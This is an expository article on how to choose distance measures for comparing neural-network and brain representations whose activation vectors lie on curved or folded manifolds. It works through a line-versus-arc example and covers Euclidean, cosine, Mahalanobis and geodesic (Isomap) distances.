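# Choosing distance measures for comparing neural representations that are curved or folded

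## What is compared, and why curvature matters

Representational similarity measures compare how two systems respond internally to the same inputs. The systems may be two artificial neural networks, two layers of one network, two brain areas, or a network and a brain. Neuroscientists use the measures to test computer models against recordings from cortex. Machine-learning researchers use them to track what changes inside a network as it trains or when its architecture changes. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), covers more than thirty such measures.

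Most of these measures use some notion of distance, and treat two inputs as similar for a given network if the network's responses to them are close together. This is simple when the responses spread out over a flat region. But if they lie along a curve that doubles back on itself, two responses can be close in a straight line and far apart along the curve, and the measures begin to disagree.

### Activation vectors and the matching problem

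When a network processes an input, such as a photograph, the activities of all the units (artificial neurons) in one layer form a list of numbers called an activation vector. With D units, the vector has D entries and marks a point in a space with one axis per unit. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe a brain region the same way, with one axis per neuron and each pattern of activity as a point. Stacking the vectors for N inputs gives a table with N rows and D columns, and this table is the representation. Each row holds the layer's response to one input, and each column holds one unit's responses to all the inputs, which neuroscientists call the unit's tuning.

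Subtracting one table from another, entry by entry, is not a valid way to compare them. The entries can't all be paired if the networks differ in size. Even if the sizes match, the columns come in an arbitrary order, as Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) point out in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*. Swapping two hidden units together with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so unit 17 in one network has no reason to correspond to unit 17 in another. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) treats this redundancy at length.

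If two networks differed only in the order of their units, a search for the best pairing could undo the difference. A more serious problem is that there may be no pairing to find. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the argument for a purely linear layer. Rotating all the layer's activation vectors about the origin makes each unit carry a mixture of what the old units carried. The next layer can reverse the rotation with its own weights, so the output stays the same. A single unit could therefore carry any feature.

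Real layers usually apply a nonlinear function to each unit's activity separately, which distinguishes the unit axes from other directions in activation space. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, tested whether trained image networks share those axes. They rotated one network's activation vectors by increasing amounts and measured at each step how well its units could be paired with another network's. The match fell steadily, which would not have happened if the axes were arbitrary. This held both between networks with different random starting weights and between networks with different architectures and training datasets.

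So some units do recur. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for pairs of neurons in independently trained models that were each other's closest match. In language models of up to 30 billion parameters, the number of such pairs grew roughly as the total neuron count raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Ten times as many neurons thus gave only three to five times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match shrank. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) found that the more cleanly a unit responds to a single concept, the better its best counterpart in another system matches it. This held in vision models and in recordings from macaque cortex, and more weakly in language models. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if two sufficiently minimal networks on a sufficiently hard task match up to a linear transformation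 in adjacent layers, they must also match unit by unit. Large networks are probably not minimal in this sense, and comparing them unit by unit would leave out most of the representation.

### Two choices in every comparison

Comparing whole representations involves two decisions that are easy to confuse because both are called "distance". The first is how to measure the distance between two inputs within one representation, such as how far apart a layer places a cat and a dog. The second is how to score one whole representation against another.

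Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe representational similarity analysis (RSA) as two separate comparisons. For each system, the researcher first fills a table with the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs, using, for example, Euclidean distance or one minus a correlation. The researcher then compares the two systems' tables, often by rank correlation. Because the tables have one row and one column per input, not per unit, nobody has to decide which neuron in one system corresponds to which in the other.

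Harvey and colleagues sort the existing measures into those that compare input-by-input tables, such as RSA and centered kernel alignment (CKA), and those that fit a mapping to align the two sets of units. In the aligning methods, the choice of distance between inputs is easy to overlook. The Procrustes distance, for example, centres both sets of activation vectors, rotates or reflects one set until it lies as close as possible to the other, and reports the gap that remains. No step specifies a distance between inputs, but the method implicitly uses Euclidean distance, because rotations and reflections preserve Euclidean distances and the Procrustes distance is zero exactly when the two tables of pairwise Euclidean distances are identical. Harvey and colleagues also prove that the Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance between input-by-input similarity matrices, so the two families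 are less distinct than they look.

Curvature matters when choosing how to measure distance between inputs. The distance between the responses to a cat and a dog can be measured in a straight line through activation space or along the surface on which the responses lie.

### Deciding what counts as the same

A measure is invariant to a change if making that change leaves every score as it was. Klabunde and colleagues put this formally. Let m(R, R′) be the score for representations R and R′. The measure m is invariant to a group of transformations if m(R, R′) = m(φ(R), φ′(R′)) for every φ and φ′ in the group. If some transformation in the group carries R onto R′, the measure cannot tell them apart and treats them as equivalent. They list the six groups that researchers usually consider:

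| Change to the activation vectors | Euclidean distances between inputs | Angles between activation vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | kept | kept |
| Rotation or reflection | kept | kept |
| Rescaling everything by one factor | multiplied by that factor | kept |
| Shifting everything by one vector | kept | generally altered |
| Any invertible linear map | generally altered | generally altered |
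| Any invertible linear map plus a shift | generally altered | generally altered |

The data don't determine which transformations a distance should ignore, so the researcher has to choose. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) makes this choice the first step of its method, and the distance follows from the transformations the researcher allows. Ignoring rotation is reasonable for a hidden layer whose axes have no particular meaning, but not for word representations constructed so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright".

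Researchers disagree about whether a measure should ignore every invertible linear map. Raghu and colleagues, as recounted by Klabunde and colleagues, argued that it should, since a linear layer coming next could reverse the map. Kornblith and colleagues objected that this goes too far when a layer has more units than there are inputs. With 500 images and 1,000 units, such a measure would treat any two layers as identical if each layer's 500 responses were linearly independent, whatever the layers had learned. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) settles on ignoring rotations and reflections as a "principled middle ground", and many others have done much the same.

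Even with a well-chosen invariance, a layer's geometry can be a poor guide to what the network computes. For example, adding a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero to a trained network leaves its output unchanged for every input, but gives every activation vector an extra coordinate and can change the distances between inputs. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies such changes in networks with one hidden layer and reduces them to adding, duplicating and rescaling units. It presents networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated tables of pairwise similarities, as well as networks that compute different functions despite having highly correlated tables. Under certain conditions, choosing the version of the network with the smallest weights leaves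 a single geometry. Without some such constraint, a high similarity score is weak evidence that two networks work alike.

### Bent, folded and curved

All six changes in the table are linear maps, with or without a shift. They keep straight lines straight, so they cannot turn a straight row of activation vectors into a curved one. A measure that treats the two rows as equivalent needs a different kind of invariance, which is described using terms from geometry.

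A manifold here is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional sheet on which the activation vectors lie. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, define it as a space that looks flat near every point and needs only d coordinates to describe each neighbourhood. This number d, the intrinsic dimension, can be far smaller than the number of units. A ring has intrinsic dimension one, because a single angle fixes any point on it. The number of dimensions of activation space the ring extends into depends instead on how it twists, as *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) explains. An experimenter who slowly turns a bar on a screen and records the responses would hope to see such a curve, although the smooth curve is an idealisation because actual data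 are a finite set of noisy points.

A geodesic is the shortest path between two points that stays on the manifold, and its length is the geodesic distance. For nearby points, this is almost the same as the straight-line distance. The lecture notes *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) show this in neural recordings from a task with targets arranged around a centre, where the two distances agree for the closest pairs and differ more as the distance grows.

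A manifold's intrinsic geometry consists of the lengths and angles measured within it, while its extrinsic geometry is the way it sits in the surrounding space. Rolling up a sheet of paper bends it without stretching it, so lengths and angles along the paper stay the same and the sheet remains intrinsically flat. A sphere is intrinsically curved, which is why a piece of orange peel can't be pressed flat without tearing or stretching. This curvature can be detected from measurements within the surface, because the angles of a triangle on a sphere add up to more than 180 degrees. *Characterizing Neural Manifolds' Properties and Curvatures using Normalizing Flows* (2025) measures intrinsic curvature in neural activity, where positive values indicate a sphere-like shape and negative values a saddle. A one-dimensional curve has no intrinsic curvature, because it can always be straightened without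 stretching, like a bent wire.

Extrinsic geometry can matter in its own right. *Emergence of robust memory manifolds* (2021) finds that the sheets of memory states in a network model are arranged like the pages of an open book rather than like crumpled paper. Measurements made within a single sheet could not distinguish these two arrangements.

Three things can happen to a sheet in activation space that people tend to run together:

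- Bending changes straight-line distances and leaves geodesic distances alone.
- Folding is bending carried so far that distant parts of the sheet come close to each other. The inputs still have different activation vectors, but a little noise may be enough to confuse them.
- In self-intersection the sheet passes through itself, and distinct inputs end up with the same activation vector. No later layer that sees only this vector can separate them again.

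*Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) constructs two cases that show how far intrinsic and extrinsic comparisons can diverge. In the first, a flat sheet is wrapped around a cylinder more and more times. The scaled Procrustes distance between the flat and wrapped sheets rises towards its maximum of 1, while the paper's intrinsic distance, which compares lengths and angles within the sheet, stays at 0. But the paper notes that the wrapped sheet passes through itself, so inputs that are separate on the flat sheet have merged, and the intrinsic distance does not reflect this. A loosely wound Swiss roll would show the same effect of bending without the merging. In the second case, tiny and very rapid displacements within a flat sheet leave the Procrustes distance near 0 but drive the intrinsic distance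 towards 1. Both constructions are extreme, and trained networks need not behave like either.

### A line and an arc

A much smaller example is enough to compare the measures. It has five inputs, with the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two representations with two units each. Representation A places the inputs 1 apart on a straight line. Representation B places them on a 300-degree circular arc centred on the origin, also 1 apart, measured along the arc. The arc therefore has length 4. Since 300 degrees is 5π/3 radians, its radius is 4 ÷ (5π/3), or about 0.764, and neighbouring inputs are 75 degrees apart.

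| Input | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.764 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.198 | 0.738 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.662 | 0.382 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | −0.540 | −0.540 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.382 | −0.662 |

B is A with its line bent into a 300-degree arc. The inputs keep their order and their spacing along the curve, but the ends nearly meet, so in a straight line input 0 is now closer to input 4 than to input 1. All five inputs remain distinct, though inputs 0 and 4 would share one activation vector if the line were bent into a full circle. The arc is given here, but an experimenter who had only the five points would have to infer it.

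Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino hold that intrinsic geometry is more informative about a network's computations than its placement in activation space. This suggests that A and B encode the same thing, since the line and the arc are intrinsically identical. Kriegeskorte and Kievit give a reason to think they don't. Other brain regions can easily group items that lie close together, so the arrangement in space affects what those regions can do with the representation. In A, a weighted sum of the two activations returns the input's value. In B, no weighted sum even rises steadily from input 0 to input 4, though a decoder that read off the angle would recover the value without error. We can't tell from the two tables of activations whether a later layer contains such a decoder.

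## Euclidean distance and cosine similarity

The Euclidean distance between two activation vectors x and y is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries:

d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x_D − y_D)²)

The Euclidean distance between activation vectors x and y is the length of the straight line between them, whether or not any input produces the activation vectors along that line. On line A, the straight line follows the data, so inputs three steps apart are at distance 3. On arc B, it cuts across the inside of the arc, so the distance is the length of a chord.

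A triangle gives the chord's length. Let the arc have radius R, and let s be the length of arc between two points. The two radii that end at these points meet at the centre at an angle of s/R radians. A line from the centre to the middle of the chord splits the triangle into two right-angled halves, each with an angle of s/2R at the centre and a longest side of R. Half the chord is therefore R sin(s/2R), and the whole chord is

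chord = 2R sin(s/2R).

For small u, sin u is close to u − u³/6. Substituting u = s/2R gives

chord ≈ s − s³/(24R²).

So the straight line is shorter than the arc by a fraction of about s²/(24R²). When s is a tenth of R, the difference is 0.04%, and doubling s quadruples it. The approximation becomes inaccurate once s is comparable to R. In the exact formula, the chord reaches its maximum length, 2R, when the points are half a circle apart, and shrinks as s grows further.

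Arc B has a radius of 0.764, so half a circle comes to 2.4 steps. The values for all ten pairs of inputs are:

| Steps apart | Number of pairs | Distance along the arc | Euclidean distance in B | Cosine similarity in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.930 | 0.259 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.476 | −0.866 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.412 | −0.707 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.764 | 0.5 |

Euclidean distance is 7% shorter than distance along the curve for neighbouring inputs, and 81% shorter for the two ends, inputs 0 and 4. This makes the ends closer than any pair of neighbours, so a search for the input most similar to input 0 would return input 4.

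The formula for a circular arc also helps as a worst case for other manifolds. *Stability and Inference of the Euler Characteristic Transform* (2023) shows that, among short curves of a given length that bend no more sharply than a circle of radius R, the circular arc has the closest endpoints. But a limit on bending doesn't guarantee that two points separated by a short chord are also joined by a short path along the manifold, because a gently curving sheet can still come back close to itself. Geometers use a quantity called the reach, which is the largest r such that every point closer than r to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. Sharp bends lower the reach, and so do places where distant parts of the manifold nearly touch.

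*Universally consistent estimation of the reach* (2021) shows that if the straight-line distance d between two points is less than 2r, where r is the reach, the path between them is at most 2r arcsin(d/(2r)). *Lower bounds for the reach and applications* (2025) derives a simpler rule that the path is at most 2d if d is less than r/2. Arc B has a reach of 0.382, half the gap between its ends, so the first bound covers only points less than 0.764 apart, and no two of the five inputs are that close. With a hundred inputs along the same arc, neighbours would be well within the limit, and d would be a good estimate of the path length.

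### Distance as ease of separation

Euclidean distance is still informative for arc B because a later layer computes its output from the activation vector it receives, not from the path along the manifold. If noise can turn one vector into another, the layer can confuse the two even when the path between them is long.

For brain recordings, Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) argue in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* that a larger Euclidean distance between the average responses to two inputs always means that a decoder can tell the inputs apart more accurately, provided that the noise is Gaussian, equally strong in every direction and the same for all inputs. Noise here means the variation in responses when the same input is presented repeatedly.

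Let x and y be the average responses to the two inputs, and σ the standard deviation of the noise in any direction. A linear readout with weights w computes w·r from a response r. Its average output differs between the inputs by w·(x − y), and its output noise has standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The ratio of this difference to the standard deviation is largest when w points from y to x, where it equals ‖x − y‖/σ. Psychologists call this ratio d′. If the two inputs are equally likely, a threshold halfway between the averages gives an error rate of Φ(−d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. No decoder, linear or nonlinear, does better under this kind of noise.

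With σ = 0.3, the best decoder confuses two neighbours on arc B about 6% of the time and the two ends about 10% of the time. On line A, the same noise would almost never confuse the ends. Predictions of which inputs the noise will confuse should therefore use the straight-line distance between the ends of the arc (0.764) rather than the distance along it (4).

Under the same noise, distance along the curve reflects how well neighbouring stimuli can be told apart, while straight-line distance also reflects confusions between dissimilar stimuli. Kriegeskorte and Wei simulated two neurons responding to 30 evenly spaced stimuli, and arranged the average responses in a straight line, a curve and a fold, all of the same length. Fisher information, which describes how well a decoder can distinguish a stimulus from its immediate neighbours, was the same for all three shapes because its total depends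 only on the length of the curve divided by the noise. Mutual information, which describes how much a response reveals about which stimulus occurred, fell as the line folded over, and fell most when noise was high.

Telling two inputs apart is easier than reading out a value. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) uses the word "explicit" for information that a downstream neuron could read out directly. In this sense, the input's value is explicit in line A but not in arc B. However, the bend in arc B makes some readouts easier. A weighted sum with a threshold can pick out any single input on the arc, such as input 2, if the weights point towards it. On line A, any threshold that lets input 2 through also lets through every input on one side of it. According to the same paper, single neurons may also be able to perform simple nonlinear readouts, such as responding to closeness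 to a stored pattern, so linear readability is a convenient standard rather than a hard limit on what brains can do.

Most artificial networks give the same response each time they process an input, so there is no σ to divide by. A version of the defence still applies. For a readout's outputs for x and y to differ by 1, its weight vector must have a length of at least 1/‖x − y‖. A later layer can therefore separate two nearby vectors only with large weights, which also magnify every other small difference in the same direction.

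### Unequal noise and whitening

The argument assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions. Suppose that on arc B the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in unit 1 and 0.25 in unit 2. Inputs 2 and 3 differ almost entirely in unit 2, and inputs 3 and 4 almost entirely in unit 1. The inputs in each pair are 0.930 apart, but d′ is 3.70 for the first pair and 1.91 for the second. The two ends of the arc have a d′ of 2.75, so they are now easier to separate than inputs 3 and 4, even though the straight-line distance between the ends is shorter.

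The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, which records how strongly each unit varies and how the units vary together, the distance is

√((x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)) = ‖Σ^(−1/2)(x − y)‖.

The right-hand side describes measuring Euclidean distance after whitening, which multiplies every activation vector by Σ^(−1/2) to make the noise equally strong in all directions. If the noise is Gaussian and the same for all inputs, this distance again tracks how well a decoder can separate them.

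Noise in real neurons often changes with the stimulus, in which case no single Σ is correct. Kriegeskorte and Wei note that if each neuron's noise is independent and Poisson, taking the square root of every response makes the noise roughly uniform. They consider stimulus-dependent noise in general an unsolved problem. *Retinal metric* (2012) avoids assuming a single Σ by comparing the full distributions of responses that two film clips evoke in the retina. The resulting distance between clips differed greatly from Euclidean distance and from any other fixed metric.

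For a network without noise, researchers usually whiten with the covariance of the responses across inputs. The formula looks the same, but it now measures how large a difference is compared with the layer's usual variation in that direction. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and found variances between about 0.015 and 36.6 along the main directions of one hidden layer. Whitening that layer stretches its weakest direction about 49 times as much as its strongest. This helps if the weak direction carries a rare but important distinction, but does harm if it carries only irrelevant variation.

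The choice of covariance for whitening also matters. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the "causal inner product", which whitens a language model's space by the covariance of its unembedding vectors, the vectors that score each vocabulary entry as a possible next token. This is meant to place independent concepts at roughly right angles. In *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) conclude that the squared length of a whitened embedding measures how atypical an input is, although some researchers had taken the length as a measure of how probable the input is. The squared length ranks inputs well, but probability cut-offs that assume a Gaussian distribution are wrong by orders of magnitude.

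Whitening can't straighten the fold because it is a linear map. It turns a circular arc into an elliptical one. On line A, whitening also needs extra steps, because unit 2 never varies and the covariance matrix therefore has no inverse.

### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors as seen from the origin:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Researchers who work with language models use it heavily because they assume that the direction of an activation vector carries the meaning and its length is incidental.

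It can look like an alternative to Euclidean distance that might cope better with curvature. For vectors of length 1 the two are almost the same measure. Expanding the squared Euclidean distance gives

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 x·y = 2 − 2 cos(x, y),

so 1 − cos(x, y) is exactly half the squared Euclidean distance. A pair with a higher cosine always has a smaller distance, and each input has the same nearest neighbours under both measures. If all the vectors share a length R other than 1, the relation becomes 1 − cos(x, y) = ‖x − y‖²/(2R²), and the rankings still agree.

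All five vectors of arc B have the same length, so cosine similarity ranks their pairs in the same order as Euclidean distance. The two ends are again the most similar pair, with a cosine of 0.5, even though they are the farthest apart along the arc.

Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors, which is also the distance between them along the surface of a sphere. This can differ from the relevant geodesic distance, which is measured along the surface where the data lie. On arc B, the shortest way around the circle from input 0 to input 4 is 60 degrees, through the gap where there are no inputs, but the path along the arc is 300 degrees.

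Cosine similarity has a different problem with Line A. When the line is centred at the origin, its inputs sit at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Of the ten pairs, the two with both inputs on the same side of the origin have a cosine of 1, and the four with inputs on opposite sides have a cosine of −1. The other four pairs include the middle input, which has length zero, so their cosine is undefined. Cosine similarity therefore preserves which side of the centre each input is on, but not the order of the inputs along the line.

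### Shared offsets and centring

Cosine similarity depends on where the origin is, unlike Euclidean distance. Adding 10 to unit 1 for every input of arc B leaves all the Euclidean distances unchanged but pushes every cosine above 0.99. It also changes the order of the cosines. Inputs 3 and 4 now have a cosine of 0.99998 and inputs 2 and 3 have a cosine of 0.995, though both pairs are one step apart.

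Activation vectors in language models often share an offset. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each vector as a shared vector μ plus random variation with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. Two unrelated vectors then have an expected cosine of about 1/(1 + σ²d/‖μ‖²), which approaches 1 as ‖μ‖ grows. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) measured an average cosine of 0.75 between random pairs of text activations in the middle layers of UniAR, a model that handles text and images. Even random pairs of one text and one image activation had a cosine of 0.65. If Mitra and Kumar's formula fits UniAR, a text cosine of 0.75 means that the shared vector's squared length is three times the expected squared length of the variation.

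An offset can also make cosine similarity depend on text length. Researchers often average the vectors of all the tokens in a text before comparing texts. Averaging keeps μ the same but shrinks the random part, so longer texts end up closer to μ and have higher cosines with each other, whatever they contain. Mitra and Kumar confirmed this using random vectors, without a language model. For the settings they used, their formula gives an expected cosine of 0.71 for two sequences of 100 vectors and 0.79 if one of them has 333. In four language models for code, the ratio of the sequence lengths alone accounted for between 52% and 75% of the variance in measured similarity between Python programs and programs in other languages.

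The usual correction is centring, which subtracts the mean activation vector from every vector before taking the cosine. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, measured its effect on cluster centres computed from a layer's activations. Centring reduced the mean cosine between these centres from 0.362 to 0.002 in the language model Pythia-160m and from 0.298 to −0.001 in the vision model DinoV2. They were examining a method for extracting interpretable features from activations, which had found similar features across repeated runs in published results. They attribute the similarity mainly to identical starting points, and show that the uncentred cosine would have inflated it further. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, centre their data before computing any metric for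 the same reason.

Researchers disagree about whether to rescale the coordinates after centring. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few coordinates with high variance and means far from zero dominated cosine similarity in language models, and proposed dividing each centred coordinate by its standard deviation. Brzozowski and Chung object that this gives special status to the individual coordinates, which they consider arbitrary in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model adds to. There is some evidence that the coordinates aren't arbitrary, since a handful of them behave so differently from the rest, but rescaling still needs a justification that centring doesn't.

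A drawback of centring is that it makes the cosines depend on which inputs are in the sample. On line A, the inputs 1 and 3 lie on opposite sides of the mean and have a cosine of −1. Extending the line to input 8 moves the mean to 4, which puts both inputs on the same side of it and makes their cosine 1. The effect is smaller on arc B, where subtracting the mean of the five points gives the two ends a cosine of 0.46 instead of 0.5, because that mean isn't quite the centre of the circle.

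Centring does not always bring a model's geometry closer to an external standard, either. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared distances between a language model's vectors for 169 demographic groups with survey data. Centring raised the correlation over all pairs from 0.185 to 0.301. But the paper focused on comparisons within a single type of group, such as combinations of age and political party. Centring lowered the correlation within all three types tested, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375, so the paper kept the raw vectors.

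### The dispute over arbitrary cosines

A deeper objection is that training may not determine the cosines at all. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies recommender systems that learn a vector for each user and item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

Let X be a table that records which of n users chose which of p items. The model learns two matrices A and B, each with p rows and k columns, and approximates X by XABᵀ. The rows of B are the item vectors and the rows of XA are the user vectors. One common training objective minimises

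‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²,

where the second term discourages large values. A and B enter this expression only through their product. So take any column of A, multiply it by a number, and divide the matching column of B by the same number. The product stays the same, and with it every prediction and the value of the objective. Training has no reason to prefer one version to the other, but the angles between the item vectors differ.

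Rescaling the coordinates of embeddings can change their cosine similarity without changing the predicted scores. For example, if two items are at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user is at (2, 1), the dot products give predicted scores of 3 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. Tripling the items' first coordinate and dividing the user's by three leaves the scores unchanged, but the items are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Rescaling the second coordinate in the same way instead gives −0.8.

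Steck and colleagues found that when k equals p, one rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters and learned 50-dimensional vectors. Three reasonable rescalings of the same solution gave very different patterns of similarity between items.

The freedom depends on the objective. If the second term penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately, as λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't change cosines. Steck and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't fully justify using cosine. Earlier experiments had found that the first objective predicts new data better, so people have good reason to use it, and cosines may still not be meaningful even when they are unique.

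Cain extends the argument from recommenders to neural networks, where the next layer, if linear, can undo any invertible linear map D. In the digits network, such a map changed the cosines by 0.13 on average but changed no predictions. The overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the map (the number in common divided by the number in either set) was 0.72, so between one and two of the ten were replaced. In a network for classifying photographs, a stronger distortion changed the nearest neighbour of 37% of the images.

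These experiments count equally against Euclidean distance, which changes under the same maps. But they only show that such maps are possible, not that training produces them. Cain inserted D as an extra step after the layer. Many layers have units that can't go below zero, and such a layer could not produce most of these maps by adjusting its own weights, so training it could not produce them either.

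The most direct reply to Steck and colleagues is Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026). Bouhsine accepts their mathematics but blames the training objective. If training requires every item vector to have length 1, the model generally can't stretch some dimensions and shrink others, because that would break the requirement. Bouhsine therefore considers cosine similarity sound for models trained with normalised vectors, such as CLIP, which matches images with captions, and SimCLR and sentence-transformers, which learn embeddings of images and sentences respectively.

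The claim in Bouhsine's proof that any rescaling changes the length of at least one item vector is slightly too strong, because stretching one dimension can compensate for shrinking another. The two items above, scaled to length 1, are (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707). Multiply the first coordinate by 1.3 and the second by 0.557, and both still have length 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.69. With at least k items in k dimensions, in no special arrangement, the only rescaling that keeps all their lengths is the one that changes nothing. Ruling out every map in Cain's larger family except rotations and reflections takes k(k + 1)/2 such items, or 1,275 for 50 dimensions. Real catalogues and image collections easily meet either requirement.

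The reply therefore holds for the final embedding of a model that normalises during training, but for little else, and Bouhsine concedes most of this. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because they already contain the arbitrary rescaling that training produced. The problem can still affect recommenders trained on plain dot products, as well as deep networks, where several mechanisms each impose an implicit scaling. Researchers who compare representations mostly look at hidden layers, and normalising CLIP's output does not normalise the layers inside it.

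Language models that assign the same probabilities can differ in the cosine similarities between their representations, though training appears to produce less of this variation than is possible. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) builds on results showing that, under certain conditions, the representations of such models match only up to an invertible linear map, which need not preserve cosine similarity. But *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) reviews earlier findings that gradient descent often produces a roughly Euclidean geometry even though the objective doesn't require one. In the Llama models, cosine similarity behaves much like the causal inner product.

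Ahnouch and Elaachak prove that a training objective based on cosine similarity cannot determine the lengths of the vectors before normalisation. Euclidean distance between such a model's raw embeddings is therefore questionable, because it depends on those lengths.

### Vector length in language models

Euclidean and cosine distance can disagree clearly inside language models because of the lengths of the activation vectors. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* (2026) measured the distances between the hidden states that different prompts produce at each layer. Some prompts were meaningful, some were unrelated to each other, and some were strings of random tokens. Raw Euclidean distances generally grew with depth for all of them, mainly because the vectors grew longer, and the growth was largely the same whether or not the prompts made sense. Centred cosine distances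 between the same states showed differences in meaning and topic.

Euclidean distances can increase simply because the vectors get longer. If a layer doubles every vector, all Euclidean distances double and all cosine similarities stay the same. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that average vector length and distance to the nearest neighbour both rise through the layers of Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, but it does not establish whether the vectors expand equally in all directions.

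This is a good reason not to compare raw Euclidean distances between layers, but a weaker reason to give up Euclidean distance within a layer. Dividing all the distances in a layer by its average vector length would also remove the shared growth, while keeping the differences in length between individual inputs. Centring can't explain the difference between the two results, since it leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. The remaining explanation is that cosine gives every centred vector the same length.

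Discarding the lengths of vectors often loses little information. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained linear readouts to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Readouts given vectors rescaled to length 1 did about as well as those given the original vectors, and readouts given only the length did little better than chance. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, found across several model families and kinds of text that models tend to predict text better when the average cosine distance between their hidden vectors is larger.

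But a vector's length also matters. When Aparin and Gaintseva pushed a model's hidden states strongly towards a concept, the generated text stayed more fluent if the vectors were allowed to grow slightly longer than if their length was held fixed. This made almost no difference to how strongly the concept came through. *The Tell-Tale Norm* found that hidden states become longer at critical steps of a model's reasoning, and used this to choose between candidate answers. Two hidden states that differ only in length have a cosine of exactly 1, so cosine similarity can't detect the difference.

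## Geodesic distance and the difficulty of estimating it

The geodesic distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them along the manifold. Arias-Castro and Chau (2020), in *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning*, measure the length of a curved path by placing points along it in order and summing the straight-line distances between consecutive points. Adding points never lowers this sum, and the path's length is the limit the sum approaches as the points get closer together.

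On arc B, as on line A, the geodesic distance is 1 between neighbouring inputs and 4 between the two ends. These values are calculated from the equation of the arc, but a researcher usually has only the activation vectors and must infer the shape of the manifold from them.

### Paths through a neighbour graph

The best-known way to do this is Isomap, which Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000) introduced in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*. It relies on straight-line distance being accurate for points that are close together, and builds long distances out of short ones:

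1. Join every pair of points closer than a threshold ε, or join each point to its K nearest neighbours. Give each link a length equal to the Euclidean distance between its ends.
2. Find the shortest route through the links between every pair of points. One simple algorithm starts with the link lengths, and with infinity for pairs that have no link. It then takes each point k in turn and replaces every d(i, j) with d(i, k) + d(k, j) if that is smaller.
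3. Place the points in a flat space of few dimensions so that their Euclidean distances match these route lengths as closely as possible.

The third step produces a map of the data, so a researcher who only needs distances can stop after the second and use the resulting distance table in RSA instead of a Euclidean one.

Tenenbaum and colleagues demonstrated Isomap on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, from which they sampled 1,000 points. Points on adjacent turns of the roll are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet. Isomap joined each point to its seven nearest neighbours, unrolled the sheet and correctly showed it to be two-dimensional, unlike methods based on Euclidean distance. Isomap also worked on 698 images of a face, each 64 by 64 pixels. Its three coordinates correlated with the face's left-right pose (0.99), its up-down pose (0.90) and the direction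 of the light (0.92).

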